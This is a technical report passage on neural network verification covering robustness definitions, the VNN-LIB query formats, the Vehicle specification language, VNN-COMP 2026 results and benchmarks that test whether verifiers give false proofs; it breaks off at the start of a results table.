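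Some inputs are not naturally real numbers, such as Cordeiro and colleagues' example of a yes/no input that a program encodes as 0 or 1. A query can allow exactly those two values, but each either/or condition makes verification much slower. The common alternative is to allow every value from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole interval covers both 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not correspond to a failure at either.

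### Four definitions of robustness

Robustness is easier to formalise than a requirement such as staying on a road, but researchers have formalised it in several ways that are not equivalent. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions, each of which places a condition on every input x within ε of a given example x̂.

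| Definition | Condition on x | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true class has the highest score | No other definition in the table |
| Strong classification robustness | The score of the true class is above η | Classification robustness, if the scores are probabilities and η > 0.5 |
| Standard robustness | The outputs differ from those at x̂ by at most δ | No other definition in the table |
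| Lipschitz robustness | The outputs differ from those at x̂ by at most L times the distance from x to x̂ | Standard robustness with δ = εL |

Classification robustness is slightly stricter than the local robustness formula given earlier, because it also requires the answer to be correct.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness because every allowed input is within ε of x̂, so the outputs can change by at most εL. The converse is false, because an output can jump by δ very close to x̂ and then stay flat. Such a network meets the standard definition but violates the Lipschitz condition, which allows almost no change at such a short distance.

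The two classification definitions are independent of the other two. Casadio and colleagues show why with a digit that a network barely recognises as a 7. If a small perturbation lowers the probability of "7" from 51% to 49%, the answer changes to 9, which violates classification robustness even though the probability has hardly changed. If the perturbation instead raises the probability from 51% to 91%, the answer stays the same, so classification robustness is not violated, but standard robustness with a small δ is.

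No network can satisfy classification robustness if two training images with different labels lie less than 2ε apart, because the point halfway between them would need both labels. Casadio and colleagues therefore advise against both classification definitions. Most image benchmarks in VNN-COMP still use the classification form. It is the easiest to explain, and its only parameter is ε. A requirement that class probabilities change by at most twice the distance between two images is harder to interpret.

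The choice also affects how much a verifier can prove. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks, with 30 hidden neurons, on pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs. Some got ordinary training, and others got an extra penalty for violating one of the definitions. The team then ran Marabou on 200 test images per data set. The percentages of images with proven standard robustness were:

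| Training | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty for violating standard robustness | 65.8 | 24 |
| Penalty for violating Lipschitz robustness | 100 | 97 |

They conclude that training for a stronger property helps in proving a weaker one, but the settings exaggerate the effect. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the Lipschitz condition limits the change in output to 1, while the standard robustness condition used in the test allows a change of δ = 10. The Lipschitz networks were therefore trained towards a limit ten times as tight as the one in the test. Training for standard robustness with δ = 1 might have done as well.

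Training for strong classification robustness barely helped. On clothing images, it raised the share with proven classification robustness from 1.5% to 2%. One possible reason is that Marabou could not handle the usual last step that turns scores into probabilities, so the networks output numbers between −100 and 100. On that scale, a class can score above the chosen η of 0.52 without having the highest score.

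No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for even one image. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) also uses a weaker property, equivalent to standard robustness, and checks it only around training points because of limitations in Marabou. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews another line of research, which designs networks so that the Lipschitz bound holds by construction. If no score can change faster than L, and the top score leads the next by m, then the answer cannot change within a distance of m/(2L). This gives a robustness radius for each input without a separate verifier.

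### What small balls leave out

All four definitions concern a small ball around a known example, and critics object that such balls leave out most of the inputs that matter. Boetius and Leue point out that the balls cover the input space only sparsely. The balls also have the wrong shape. Any reader would still recognize a handwritten digit moved sideways by one pixel, but the move turns some black pixels white. That is a change of 1 in the maximum norm, ten times the ε that Casadio and colleagues used, so the shifted image falls outside the ball. Yet the ball contains countless patterns of faint noise that no camera would produce.

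One reply is that nothing better is available for most data. Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs the network can receive in operation, which researchers call the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of it in most cases, so a union of small regions around training examples serves as an approximation. This explains the practice, but the objection stands because the space between the regions remains uncovered. The objection applies mainly to proofs, since a counterexample inside a region reveals a real weakness however little of the input space that region covers.

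Other researchers have changed the shape of the region. One VNN-COMP benchmark puts a generator network in front of a digit classifier. The generator takes an image and a few extra numbers and produces a slanted version of the digit, and the query lets the extra numbers vary. The resulting proof covers a change that people would recognise, but only for the slanted digits the generator can produce, so the generator becomes part of the specification.

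The MetaRoom benchmark uses geometry instead of a generator. Its creators use a detailed 3D scan to compute how each pixel changes when a camera moves, and take each pixel's lowest and highest values as the input box. Ladner and colleagues give typical movements of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees of rotation. Real cameras do move in these ways, but any real camera shake is far larger.

When the inputs have a clear meaning, engineers can write a specification without example points. ACAS Xu, the set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified, has five inputs, including distance and speed. One of its properties requires that the network never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This rule covers a whole region of inputs, and an aviation expert can judge whether it is right, but no comparable rule exists for the pixels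 of a photograph.

A specification can also cover all pairs of nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space. Requiring the same answer for every pair would forbid the network from ever changing its answer, so Cordeiro and colleagues point to a version that permits changes close to the decision boundary, where the network's confidence is low. Like monotone braking, this property compares two runs of the network.

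### A robustness query in VNN-LIB

The earlier claim about the toy braking network was that it brakes hard (b ≥ 3) for every gap between 29 and 31 m and every closing speed between 9 and 11 m/s. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the query looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)   ; gap
(declare-const X_1 Real)   ; closing speed
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; braking command

(assert (>= X_0 29.0))
(assert (<= X_0 31.0))
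(assert (>= X_1 9.0))
(assert (<= X_1 11.0))
(assert (< Y_0 3.0))
```

The network is in a separate ONNX file. By convention, names beginning with X stand for the network's inputs and names beginning with Y stand for its outputs.

The last line contains the opposite of the requirement. Solvers look for values that satisfy a list of constraints, and they have no way to express "for all". The writer therefore uses the fact that a "for all" statement is true exactly when it has no exception:

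not (for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))) = there is an x with P(x) and not Q(f(x))

P describes the allowed inputs and Q the required output. In version 1.0, the writer has to negate Q by hand, which is easy to get wrong. If the last line were (>= Y_0 3.0), the tool would return SAT as soon as it found one reading that leads to hard braking, so a correct network would look faulty.

For a classifier, negating the requirement also turns "and" into "or". The requirement that class 7 score higher than class 0, class 1 and all the others becomes "class 0 scores at least as high as class 7, or class 1 does, or ...". Each pixel needs its own lower and upper limit, so Cordeiro and colleagues estimate that the full query for one digit image takes a couple of thousand lines, compared with one line in mathematical notation.

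### What version 2.0 adds

Roy and colleagues list four faults in version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted slightly different dialects. It allowed only one network with one input and one output. Users could not state which kind of numbers the network uses. It also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact definition of the mathematical problem a query stands for, so it was impossible to prove that a tool handled queries correctly.

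Version 2.0, which they published in May 2026, addresses all four. The monotone-braking requirement from the first section, which needs two runs of one network, shows the main change. Without the line for the version number, it reads:

```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

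(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (<= V[0] 100.0))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 30.0))
(assert (< Y[0] W[0]))
```

The two runs have the same closing speed, but "near" has the smaller gap. The last line describes a violation, in which braking is weaker at the smaller gap. The tool should return SAT because of the flaw found earlier between gaps of 5 m and 10 m.

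The "equal-to" line requires both names to refer to the same model file. A similar line, "isomorphic-to", links two networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a network and a copy that has been retrained or stores its weights in fewer bits. As with "equal-to", the solver can reuse bounds across the two networks. A query can also declare a hidden layer and constrain its values, which helps when a property concerns an encoder's internal representation.

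The word "real" in the example is a type. The type "float32" would instead mean the 32-bit numbers that the deployed program uses, with their rounding. Many solvers ignore this rounding, and Roy and colleagues decided not to ban them. The type "real" explicitly allows a solver to ignore rounding, and whoever writes the query accepts that the result may not hold for the running program.

Under the new semantics, a query is true if some choice of inputs satisfies all assertions. This definition depends on what the network computes, but ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation describes the convolution operator, a basic part of image networks, in one sentence without a formula. Roy and colleagues therefore left a placeholder in their definition for a formal semantics of ONNX, which has not yet been filled. They checked the rest of the definition with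 Agda, an interactive theorem prover. A working group began work on a precise version of part of ONNX in 2024 but has not announced a release date.

Four benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 exist only in the new format, and two of them use ACAS Xu. Monotonic ACAS Xu has 50 instances over 31 networks, and isomorphic ACAS Xu has 50 instances over 50 networks. The organisers had not received descriptions of these two when they wrote their report, but the names match the uses that Roy and colleagues give for "equal-to" and "isomorphic-to". On most other benchmarks, a tool that did not support a construct in the new format could use a version 1.0 file instead. These benchmarks have no such file, so they test whether tools can handle several networks in one query.

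### One specification for training, verification and proof

Even in version 2.0, a query can refer only to numbers inside the network. Someone still has to convert metres to rescaled inputs, negate the property and split it into cases. The Vehicle language automates this work. In the road example, the user writes the rescaling (r + 4)/8 and the condition Φ in metres, and a compiler produces three outputs from that text.

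For verification, the compiler produces the two queries given earlier by removing every variable that is not an input or output of the network. It solves x0 = (r + 4)/8 for r, which gives r = 8·x0 − 4, and substitutes the result wherever r appears. This is easy for a single variable, but the general method for n linear equations takes time proportional to n³, which is slow for images. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, avoid most of this work by solving for whole arrays at once where they can. In their tests, compile time grew linearly with the number of inputs, up to 6,000. The ten standard ACAS Xu properties became 42 queries in about half a second. If a solver finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into real-world units.

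A specification still cannot mix "for all" and "there exists", because solvers accept only "there exists". The compiler must also be able to solve for the user's variables, so a version with a linear equation solver accepts only linear rescaling.

For training, the compiler turns the specification into a loss function, a number that training reduces. A condition such as a ≤ b can become max(a − b, 0), which is zero when the condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. Training with this loss is useful because networks seldom acquire such properties from data alone, as the near-zero results for ordinary training in the Casadio experiment show. A low loss on sampled inputs does not guarantee that the network meets the specification, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

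For the proof about the whole car, the compiler translates the specification into Agda code. The network is too large to reproduce in Agda, so the code declares it as a function without defining it and obtains the verified property from Vehicle. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file with each result. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until a verifier checks the new file.

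Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the loss function and the queries both match the specification, which rules out training for one property and verifying another. They have not proved that the export to Agda matches it too. Agda also does not check the verifier's verdict that Vehicle reports, and every step treats the network's numbers as exact reals. CAISAR, another specification language, connects to more verifiers, but it does not close the embedding gap or support training.

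### Building the specification into the network

Before version 2.0, researchers used a cruder workaround for conditions that were too complicated for the query language. They extended the network with layers that computed the condition, then wrote a simple query about the enlarged network.

The benchmark ml4acopf does this for power grids. Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce so that demand is met at low cost without overloading any line. This optimisation problem is slow to solve, so researchers train a network to predict the solution from the demand. A prediction can violate the laws of physics or the limits of the equipment, and the benchmark limits how badly this can happen when demand varies. It covers four kinds of constraint:

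- The power flowing into and out of each junction must balance.
- No line may carry more than its limit.
- Each generator must stay within its range.
- Each voltage must stay within its range.

Power flow depends on sines and cosines of voltage angles, which VNN-LIB cannot express. The proposers therefore attached a second part to the network that computes the size of each violation from the prediction. The query then only has to compare those outputs with a tolerance, but the verifier must handle sines, cosines and squares as well as ReLUs. The proposers also adjusted the demand range and the tolerance according to how easily a standard attack found a counterexample. A proof at those settings is a good test of a verifier, but it does not show that the error would be acceptable on a real grid.

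LinearizeNN needed a smaller addition. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft, and its proposers had approximated the network by a set of linear formulas, each valid in one region. They wanted to prove that the true output y stays close to the formula:

Ax + b + lower margin ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + upper margin

The limits on y depend on the input x, but the query format of the time required fixed limits on outputs. The solution was to add a skip connection, which copies the inputs past all the layers to the output, and then a linear layer that combines them with y. The difference y − (Ax + b) becomes an ordinary output, and the query only has to bound it between two constants. The wildfire detector in the later case studies also relies on added layers.

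### What has to be trusted

Added layers put part of the specification in a file that looks like part of the network. If a layer in ml4acopf computed the power balance with the wrong sign, a verifier could correctly return UNSAT for a property that nobody wanted. The real system also runs a different file, so a proof about the enlarged one applies to the deployed network only if the copied weights and layers are identical. Engineers can run both files on many inputs and compare the results, but this can miss differences on inputs they didn't try. Version 2.0 removes the need to merge copies of a network and allows direct comparisons between inputs and outputs, but it still has no sines or cosines, so ml4acopf would need its extra layers even today.

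The embedding in the specification must also match the one in the deployed program. If the car's software rescaled its readings with (r + 5)/10 instead of (r + 4)/8, the car could still leave the road even if every query were UNSAT. This match is hard to ensure for cameras. Cordeiro and colleagues cite measurements by Cidon and colleagues in which the accuracy of a complete image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing, differed by 6% between platforms.

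No tool can check whether the first formula matches the requirement as stated in words. The best available safeguard is to write that formula in units an expert in the field can understand, which is the strongest practical argument for languages like Vehicle. An expert could still approve the car's specification without questioning its assumption that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per step.

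## What tool competitions measure

Complexity theory cannot predict which queries a verifier will solve in practice, so researchers test the tools in competitions. VNN-COMP, the main competition for open-loop properties, has run annually since 2020. Ladner and colleagues report that 11 teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 edition.

### The rules in 2026

An instance is one network, one specification and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 100 images for the same classifier. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. The teams voted on which benchmarks should count towards the main ranking. The 24 that at least half of the teams supported formed the regular track, with 3,373 instances, and the other six formed the extended track.

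The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines. Each team could pick one of three machine types that cost about the same. One type had 64 processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU), and the other two had fewer cores and a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a GPU machine.

A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and lost 150 for each wrong one. It got no points for answering "unknown", crashing or timing out, and no bonus for speed. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100 and no tool got less than zero. The highest possible score in the regular track was 2,400.

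Because of this scaling, small benchmarks count as much as large ones. The smallest benchmark in the regular track, on safety certificates for controllers, has 12 instances, while safeNLP, on sentence classification, has 1,080, so one instance of the first counts as much as 90 of the second.

### Results

α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2344.0 points. Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with 2278.6, ahead of PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, with 1813.6. NeuralSAT, which borrows its search method from SAT solvers, came fourth with 1725.5. The first three finished in the same order in the extended track, where α,β-CROWN got the maximum of 600.

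| Tool | Place | Score (maximum 2,400) | Solved (of 3,373) | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| Bright | 7 | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
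| ACT | 10 | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |

Small differences in results can change these scores a lot. More than half of the 65-point gap between the first two tools comes from one benchmark of 45 traffic-sign instances, on networks whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, a difference of 14 instances that put Vibecheck 39 points behind. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances but scored zero on that benchmark because the organisers judged 86 of its answers wrong or unsupported. With 89 points there, it would have ranked above PyRAT.

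Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP and optimised slopes with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. It gave no wrong answers in the regular track. nnenum, an older tool from the same group, came eleventh.

The result shows that two people with a coding agent can now quickly build a tool that competes with one based on years of research. They had favourable conditions, since most of the methods they used were already in the literature and public benchmarks made it easy to measure progress. The competition does not test how well Vibecheck works on networks unlike those in the benchmarks.

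SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool from the first section, shows how many instances are easy. Using only a standard attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, it solved 1,551 instances, or 46% of the regular track. But 823 of those come from the safeNLP benchmark, and without it the share drops to 32%.

SuperSimple, a basic tool, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, the best tool, but only 27% as many proofs. A standard attack usually finds a counterexample when a property is false, so the two tools differ mainly in how many true properties they can prove. SuperSimple's developer also proposed using it to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. By that standard, the malware classification benchmark is too easy, because SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances.

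### What makes an instance hard

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to a benchmark's difficulty. The table compares six benchmarks by network size, number of inputs that can vary and average time limit.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit | Most instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
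| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 200 of 200 by ACT, 123 by the next best tool |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |

VGG-16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, is the largest network in the competition. Its specifications allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Each neuron in an early layer looks at only a small patch of the image, so changing one pixel leaves most of those neurons unchanged. The verifier then has to handle far fewer unstable neurons than expected for a network of this size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, and three other tools proved 15 or 16.

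The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder for most tools to verify. Every input value can change by up to 1/255, and transformers multiply numbers that all depend on the input, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The benchmark's creators had also removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample or a CROWN-style method easily found a proof. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200, and Vibecheck proved 111.

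ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances. That is surprising, because on the CIFAR-100 benchmark it produced only 35 proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 127. Either ACT is unusually good at transformers or some of these proofs are wrong. The results don't show which, because the competition accepts a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's creators had already removed the images where counterexamples were easiest to find. ACT's result also set the 100-point mark, so α,β-CROWN scored only 61.5 on this benchmark.

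The quadrotor benchmark, which tests whether a learned controller is stable, has the smallest network in the table. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances. No other tool proved any of them, and the next best found nine counterexamples.

Giving verifiers more time often helps less than one might expect. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers with a limit of one hour per query. To compare GPU tools fairly with cheaper ones, König also calculated how many queries the GPU tools would have solved for the same money, which reduced their limit to about 77 seconds per query. With this shorter limit, α,β-CROWN would still have solved 2,245 of the 2,247 queries it had solved with the one-hour limit for ReLU networks that read handwritten digits, and 1,819 of 1,828 for ReLU networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

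### Certified training

The time limit matters more for networks trained with certified training, which aims to make a network provably robust. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the error over all inputs near each example, whereas adversarial training reduces the error on the worst nearby inputs that an attack can find, which may not be the worst that exist.

Developers usually compute that limit with interval bounds, which are fast but can be loose. Certified training penalises a network for a loose bound even if the network is robust. This pushes the weights towards values that give tight bounds, which makes the network easier to verify but rules out many accurate networks.

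MTL-IBP, the method behind the competition's certified-training benchmark, is a compromise:

loss = (1 − w) · adversarial loss + w · interval-bound loss

A small weight w helps accuracy but leaves more work for the verifier. The benchmark's creator trained six networks this way, including the CIFAR-10 networks mentioned in the first section, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

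| Training data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

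Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the verifier proved the network both correct and robust. Making networks certifiably robust considerably lowers their ordinary accuracy. Even the best CIFAR-10 network here misclassifies about 15% of unaltered images, compared with less than 5% for good networks with ordinary training.

At 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on too many queries to show whether the wide network is more robust than the normal one within this time limit. If every query that timed out was robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of images and the normal one on 72.6%. If none was, the figures would be 60.3% and 66.0%. Across the six networks, the 2,994 queries that timed out took about 35 days of computing time in total.

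For the competition, the creator chose ten queries per network based on how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them: two under 10 seconds, two between 10 and 100 seconds, three between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 queries, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

### Selected instances, tuned tools and simplified systems

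The result of 38 out of 60 is largely due to how the creator chose the instances, since α,β-CROWN had already solved 42 of them in the earlier runs. On the full set of 60,000 queries for the same six networks, it reached a verdict on 95%, compared with 63% in the competition. An engineer therefore cannot infer from a VNN-COMP percentage what share of everyday queries a tool would settle.

Other benchmarks also use selected instances. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could verify, which helps explain why SuperSimple has no proofs on either.

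The ReLUSplitter benchmark makes queries harder by rewriting the network without changing what it computes. Its creators turn stable neurons into unstable ones. One way to do this uses the identity

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t

which holds for every z. If a neuron is always active and t lies strictly between the limits on z, the two ReLUs that replace it are both unstable, although the output is the same. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances in this benchmark, but SuperSimple solved only 52. How hard a property is to prove thus depends partly on how the developers happened to write down the network.

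Choosing among benchmarks is necessary because many no longer distinguish between the best tools. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Of the 209 regular instances it failed to solve, 190 came from five image classification benchmarks.

Tuning also raises the scores. NNV's developers, whose tool came fifth, choose a different strategy for each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT uses the same settings for all of them. The rules limit tuning somewhat. According to the VNN-COMP website, benchmarks should generate their instances from a random seed, so teams can prepare for a network and a type of specification but don't know the exact images. An engineer with a new network would not have a tool already tuned for it, and the organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future editions.

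Some systems had to be simplified before they could enter, so the proofs apply to the simplified versions, not the originals. The object-detection benchmark is named after YOLO, a widely used detector, but its creators replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and are about 60% accurate. In the quadrotor benchmark, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion. The database index in the computer-systems benchmark is a single network instead of the original tree of networks.

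Competitors also propose many of the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and several organisers entered tools of their own. The 2026 results give little sign that this favoured the team's own methods, since α,β-CROWN scored below 100 on only three benchmarks, all of which its team had proposed.

### Comparisons between years and between tools

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition with the same scoring but different contents. It had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Of the seven ranked tools, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. NNV and nnenum swapped places under an alternative scoring method that the organisers considered.

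Scores from 2025 and 2026 are not comparable, because the benchmarks changed and each score depends on the best tool in the field that year. Three benchmarks that NNV's developers listed under the extended track in 2025, including VGG-16, counted towards the main ranking in 2026. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, yet both reports list the same version of its code. If the listing is correct, NeuralSAT fell because the competing tools and the benchmarks changed.

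Results on a benchmark that has stayed the same are a better sign of progress. Some of the 186 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the tools solve the same instances or different ones. König studied this by running all eight verifiers with their default settings, as someone without inside knowledge would. The results differed from the competition's. Of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks for CIFAR-10 photographs, α,β-CROWN solved 1,828, while BaDNB, an older GPU tool, solved 2,332. Of 600 queries about digit networks with tanh activations, α,β-CROWN solved 319, while VeriNet solved 556 on a single processor core.

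Some of these gaps have little to do with the quality of the algorithms. Many tools failed with errors because they did not support a layer or an input format, even though every network was in the standard ONNX format. These failures still matter to users, because an error, like a timeout, leaves them without a verdict.

König also measured what each tool adds to a group by counting the queries that only it could solve. On ReLU networks for digits, α,β-CROWN solved the most queries of the three GPU tools, but it added nothing to the group because each of those queries was also solved by at least one of the other two. BaDNB solved only about half as many, including eight that neither of the other tools solved.

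König concludes that verifiers strongly complement one another and recommends running several in parallel, but the measured gains from doing so were modest. The two best non-GPU tools, splitting an hour between them, solved 963 CIFAR-10 queries, compared with 915 for the better tool alone. On digit-classification queries, the total rose from 1,799 to 1,817.

When König applied the same analysis to the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN clearly dominated the other GPU tools. But Marabou, which runs without a GPU, solved 36 convolutional-network instances that no other tool could, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN. König attributes the difference between the two studies mainly to the number of networks, 79 against 17. Tuning is another plausible cause, because the competition's developers had adapted their tools to the benchmarks. The studies differ in both respects, so it is unclear from them which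 mattered more.

The choice of ε can also change how the tools rank. On digit networks, Marabou performed much worse than most of the other non-GPU tools for small ε, but as well as them or better for large ε.

A tool's overall rank can understate its performance on particular benchmarks. In 2026, Bright came seventh overall, largely because it supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and so entered just 11 benchmarks. On TinyImageNet, it solved 140 of 200 instances, while NeuralSAT solved 136 and PyRAT solved 110. An engineer with a ReLU image classifier would learn more from the TinyImageNet results than from the overall ranking.

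## Whether the verifiers themselves can be trusted

A sound method can still produce false proofs if the program that implements it has a bug. The competition often cannot catch them, because it counts a proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Marabou reported proofs for the whole vision transformer benchmark in 2023, which no other tool could refute. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou called. ACT's surprising 200 proofs in 2026 are on the same benchmark.

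Researchers have therefore built queries whose answers they know in advance.

### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench consists of 26 small networks in which Zhou and colleagues planted 206 counterexamples. For each counterexample, they chose a random input and a random point near the edge of the allowed region around it. They then trained the network to misclassify that point and classify the rest of the region correctly.

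These two goals conflict, because a confident error at one point tends to spread to its neighbours. The training therefore requires the wrong class to win by only a small margin. It also defends against attacks from the last 300 rounds as well as the newest one. When training used only the newest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden. In the two networks measured, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input.

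Zhou and colleagues kept only the points that two strong attacks failed to find. They also added 260 ordinary instances so developers could not assume every property was false. They then ran four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per query.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
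| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 of 206 | Tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 of 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | None |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which SuperSimple also uses. The library had a bug in its handling of average pooling layers, which slide a small window over an image and replace the numbers inside it with their mean. It computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and returned wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different amount. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would have shown them agreeing on false proofs, since both relied on the same faulty code. The library's developers have since fixed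 the bug.

Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version gave no false proofs, but it does not support the transformer networks on which 19 of the 29 errors occurred.

Some of the zeros behind this table are weak evidence of soundness, because the verifier proved nothing on those networks and so could not have proved anything false. Only Marabou 2023 proved any of the ordinary instances on the tanh networks. PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved nothing on the average pooling networks.

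SoundnessBench also misses fairly large errors, so passing it rules out only some serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input range and the computed bounds, and tested them on four networks. The first false proof appeared only when the bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. In another experiment, they made the tools randomly discard some of the new subproblems at each step of branch and bound. The tools could discard more than a third without giving a false proof.

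VNN-COMP has adopted SoundnessBench as a benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that every instance in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, so any UNSAT answer, which claims that none exists, probably meant a bug. The 2026 edition has 60 instances, some with counterexamples and some without. SuperSimple's standard attack found no counterexamples in these instances, while α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 and Vibecheck found 39.

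### Answers known by construction

SAT ReLU, another VNN-COMP benchmark, consists of networks built from 3-SAT formulas. Its creator generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables, and converted each into a network using a method similar to the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the correct answer for each instance is known.

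In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 problems correctly. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples and 39 of the 50 proofs, and gave no wrong answers. CORA got 99 right and one wrong, and SuperSimple got 65 right and 14 wrong. The test networks have a single hidden layer and only ReLUs, so a perfect score is no evidence about bugs in pooling or attention layers.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, work in the opposite direction and build networks that are robust by design but hard to verify. One of their nine constructions uses pairs of neurons that receive the same number s but have different biases, for example

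ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1)

This difference is never negative, because the first term is always at least as large as the second. But if s lies between −1 and 1, interval bounds give 0 to 1.1 for the first term and 0 to 0.9 for the second, which only show that the difference is at least −0.9. Adding more pairs makes the query harder without changing the answer.

Another construction computes the exact distance from an input to the nearest counterexample and sets ε slightly below it. A third prepends layers that map the whole allowed region to a single point, so the network's output cannot change within that region, however large the network is.

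Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 such instances, with ten minutes for each. The right answer was always UNSAT.

| Verifier | Proved | False counterexamples | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
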